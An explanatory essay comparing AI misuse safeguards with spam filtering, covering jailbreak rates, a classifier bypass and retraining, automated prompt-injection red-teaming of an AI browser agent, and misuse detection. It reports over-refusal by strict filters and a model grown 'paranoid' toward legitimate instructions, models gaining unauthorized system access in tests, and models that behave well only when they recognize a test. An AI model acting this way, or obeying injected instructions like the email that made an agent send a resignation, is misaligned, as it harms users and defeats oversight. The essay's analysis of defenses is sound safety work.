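The filter used much less compute and refused far fewer harmless requests than before, but the two attack results are not comparable. The 4.4% is the share of prepared attacks that worked, while the 198,000 attempts include all the failures of people searching for an attack that would work. Those attempts took over 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work for one person. A well-funded group could do that much in a few weeks and might need only one success.

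Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, much as a spammer's disguise can weaken the sales pitch. On a test of advanced science questions, some jailbreaks reduced the model's score from 74% to as little as 32%. The loss varied between methods, and Anthropic thinks attackers can probably find ones that preserve more of the model's ability. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper on the new system, notes that adversaries typically develop new attacks on defenses that used to work.

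### One bypass and its repair

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with unusually strict cybersecurity filters. Three days later, the US government placed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the filters. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough, so it withdrew the model from everyone. Access returned on July 1, under terms that Bove (2026) called a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

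Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. As in Lowd and Meek's experiment with padded spam, that figure is for a technique the engineers already knew about. The new classifier also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible".

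Developers sometimes fix more than the reported attack. When government testers found a universal jailbreak in an earlier system, Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of patching that one jailbreak.

Anthropic considered the Fable 5 bypass minor because less capable models could find the same software flaws. It has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. A bypass scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lack, works for many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to discover. Its score can therefore fall even if nobody fixes it, once other tools give attackers the same abilities.

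Unlike with most email, letting a dangerous request through is usually worse than blocking a legitimate one. Suppose it is 1,000 times as bad. The formula F / (F + N) then gives a threshold of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, so the filter should block a request that is 99.8% likely to be harmless. Anthropic hasn't published such a ratio, but it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless and calls this a safety margin. It passes these requests to a less capable model, so the user may still get a useful answer.

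At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions because misuse could be catastrophic. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in tests affected by the safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that engineers then rewrote the rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, these changes reduced the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85%.

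The next version, Fable 5.1, interrupted programmers for cybersecurity reasons about 60% less often, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the drop came from a rule change that let the model look for software flaws, so the number, like Meta's moderation figures, reflects both a better filter and a looser rule. Neither the 85% nor the 60% measures how many dangerous requests the new filters missed.

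A more capable model can also need a stricter filter. Anthropic widened Fable 5.1's margin because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks. In the formula, a greater ability to do damage raises N and lowers the threshold, so an equally accurate filter will refuse more harmless requests. Fable 5.1 still had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, though more than the less capable Opus 5. Training a model to refuse can have the same trade-off. In programming tests, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but refused more legitimate ones too.

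### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

ChatGPT Atlas, a browser from OpenAI, includes an agent that can click, type and send email for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company searches for attacks on it:

1. A language model writes a prompt injection and tries it on a simulated copy of the agent.
2. The attacking model receives a record of the agent's reasoning and actions, revises the attack and tries again. Outside attackers can't see all of this record.
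3. Training rewards the attacking model for success, so it gets better at finding attacks.
4. Engineers train the agent on attacks that still work, strengthen other safeguards and release the new version.

In one demonstration, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. The attacking model also found strategies that human testers had missed. OpenAI hopes to find such attacks before outsiders do, which would shorten the period when a new evasion works.

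Even so, OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". As with spam filtering, the company expects to keep pace with attackers as they adapt. It aims to make attacks harder and reduce the harm they do. OpenAI did not publish block rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the retraining helped. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) cites experts who called the risks "a feature not a bug".

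Newer models seem harder to fool. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, had the best result so far on an outside company's prompt injection test. But attackers have become more persuasive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that early attacks often gave the agent a plain order, while the most effective ones now resemble the tricks con artists use on employees. One such attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 worked 50% of the time in testing. Filters that screen incoming text usually miss these attacks, because spotting them is like spotting a lie without knowing the background.

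OpenAI therefore also limits what an agent can do after an attacker has fooled it, much as a shop can cap the refunds an employee may give, however convincing the customer is. For example, a safeguard called Safe Url checks for attempts to send information from a conversation to a third party. It either blocks them or shows the user the information and asks for permission. This is more like the chip in a payment card than a spam filter, because it doesn't depend on recognizing the attacker's latest wording. A careless user can still approve the transfer, just as cardholders have given their passcodes to criminals.

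### Finding the attacks that got through

People who receive spam often report it, but a user who has obtained forbidden help from an AI system has no reason to report it, so developers have to find these failures themselves. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run fast classifiers during conversations and more powerful ones afterwards, to look for jailbreaks that the fast ones had missed.

Having the model review its own conversations takes less computing, because it has already processed them. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then states whether the conversation may involve harm, what kind, and how urgently a person should look at it. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and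 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't count harm that both missed. A 1% false-positive rate can also produce many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, the method would flag 78 of them and about 10,000 harmless ones. That is far too many mistakes for automatic blocking, but the priority scores can help reviewers decide where to look first. Zhang and colleagues report that the method revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

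Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, propaganda and scams. Anthropic used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, which it says persistent attackers continuously test. The report covers only notable cases that Anthropic found, so it can't show what share of misuse goes undetected.

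Privacy can also limit the supply of labels. Some businesses don't allow Anthropic to keep their conversations, which makes misuse spread over many requests hard to spot. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for such misuse while the data stay in the customer's own cloud storage. By default, the customer's staff do any human review, so Anthropic may learn less from each case than a mail provider learns from a spam report.

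### What carries over from spam

The comparison with spam works well for jailbreaks and prompt injection. People can phrase a request in an unlimited number of ways, attackers respond to each defense, and developers base many of their fixes on attacks that worked. The theoretical guarantees that retraining will settle down assume that attackers have a limited set of disguises or respond predictably, and neither seems realistic here. Anthropic and OpenAI both expect new attacks to keep appearing.

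The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. One important difference is that people react to the same scam in different ways, while copies of one agent share the same weaknesses, so an attack that works on one copy may work on many. But the developer can also update all the copies at once, which nobody can do for people.

Developers have other advantages over mail providers. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a review from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists five kinds of safeguard: removing dangerous material from a model's training data, training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, restricting who may use it and testing it before release. A mail provider can monitor accounts and restrict its own users, but it can't make an outside spammer less capable of writing spam.

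Restricting access can also reduce the trade-off between false positives and misses. A security researcher and a criminal may send the same request, and no classifier can tell them apart from the wording alone. Anthropic therefore offers vetted professionals Mythos 5.1, which has looser safeguards than Fable 5.1. Vetting adds information about the user, as sender authentication did for email.

Identity checks don't stop all abuse. Anthropic says companies copying its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. The checks also do little against prompt injection, because the user is honest and the attacker is someone else. An attacker blocked by one developer can also try another's model, much as card fraud moved to purchases that didn't use the chip.

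AI companies also have a harder time keeping their countermeasures secret, because legitimate customers need to know whether a poor answer is the best the model can do. Facebook could hide its response from phishers without affecting many honest users. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5 less helpful with some requests about developing advanced language models, without telling the user. After an outcry, the company apologized and made these interventions visible.

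Retraining a model to resist misuse can also cause new faults in the model, whereas retraining a separate spam filter doesn't change the mail. simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that*, argues that training a model to withstand every attempt at misuse can make it "paranoid" about anything nearby, and so unwilling to follow legitimate instructions. The evidence is the writer's interpretation of one incident, in which a model resisted their cofounder, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is. But a developer who measured only jailbreaks would miss it.

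### Failures that never become labels

The comparison is most doubtful for failures that are too rare, too severe or too well hidden for retraining to fix. Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) argues that if this process is enough to make advanced AI safe, humanity will probably survive. He expects disasters to happen mostly where the process fails, so he argues that people trying to prevent them should concentrate on those cases.

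Retraining works unusually well for spam because one missed message does little harm, the recipient can usually recognize it, and a report may arrive within minutes. If a filter misses thousands of messages a day, its developers have thousands of chances to improve it. If an AI system helps someone start a pandemic, the developer gets one labeled example, too late to prevent the harm.

Testing can't easily make up for the missing experience. If engineers run 100,000 realistic trials and see no catastrophic failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 33,000, since a system with that rate would have a 5% chance of passing every trial. With ten million uses a day, it would fail about 300 times daily. An attacker who searches for failures could find them faster than random trials would.

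Hidden faults are harder still, because they can produce false labels. If a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test, engineers will label it safe, just as a bank labels an unnoticed fraud a genuine payment. Training may then reward the model for hiding the fault better. Asking the model to assess its own conversations may not help, since it could conceal its faults there too.

Defenders of learning through deployment reply that engineers can learn from a system without it causing a catastrophe. OpenAI argues that attacking real systems, responding to their failures and releasing fixes is a familiar way to improve security. Its automated attacker produces examples of harmful actions without harming a user. Engineers can also learn from smaller accidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an investigation into incidents in which models gained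 unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Even if developers must get some future system right the first time, they can learn from less dangerous systems beforehand.

How much this helps depends on whether the earlier failures resemble the later ones. An automated attacker can practice only attacks that it can discover and the engineers know to reward. A more capable model might also behave differently because it can recognize a test or has opportunities that earlier models lacked. Anthropic says its automated tests provide less coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, where unfamiliar failures may be more likely.

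Developers can also start with strict limits and loosen them gradually, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's biology filter. Most early mistakes are false positives, which users notice and report. This is better than waiting for dangerous misses, but developers learn from complaints about refusals only where the filter is too strict. If they loosen it too far, there may be no complaint before somebody causes serious harm.

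Critics of Wentworth's argument also object to treating iteration as either working or failing. Feedback can be better or worse, and researchers can sometimes turn a seemingly untestable problem into one they can experiment on. Researchers who focus only on cases where iteration fails could miss these opportunities. Wentworth's argument remains persuasive where there is no good substitute for the real failure, because success on easier problems is little evidence about those cases.

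In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, a response to Wentworth, Max Harms considers whether engineers could start with a fairly powerful AI that usually accepts correction and carefully improve it until it always does. Harms takes the possibility seriously, but thinks trying to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and probably fail.
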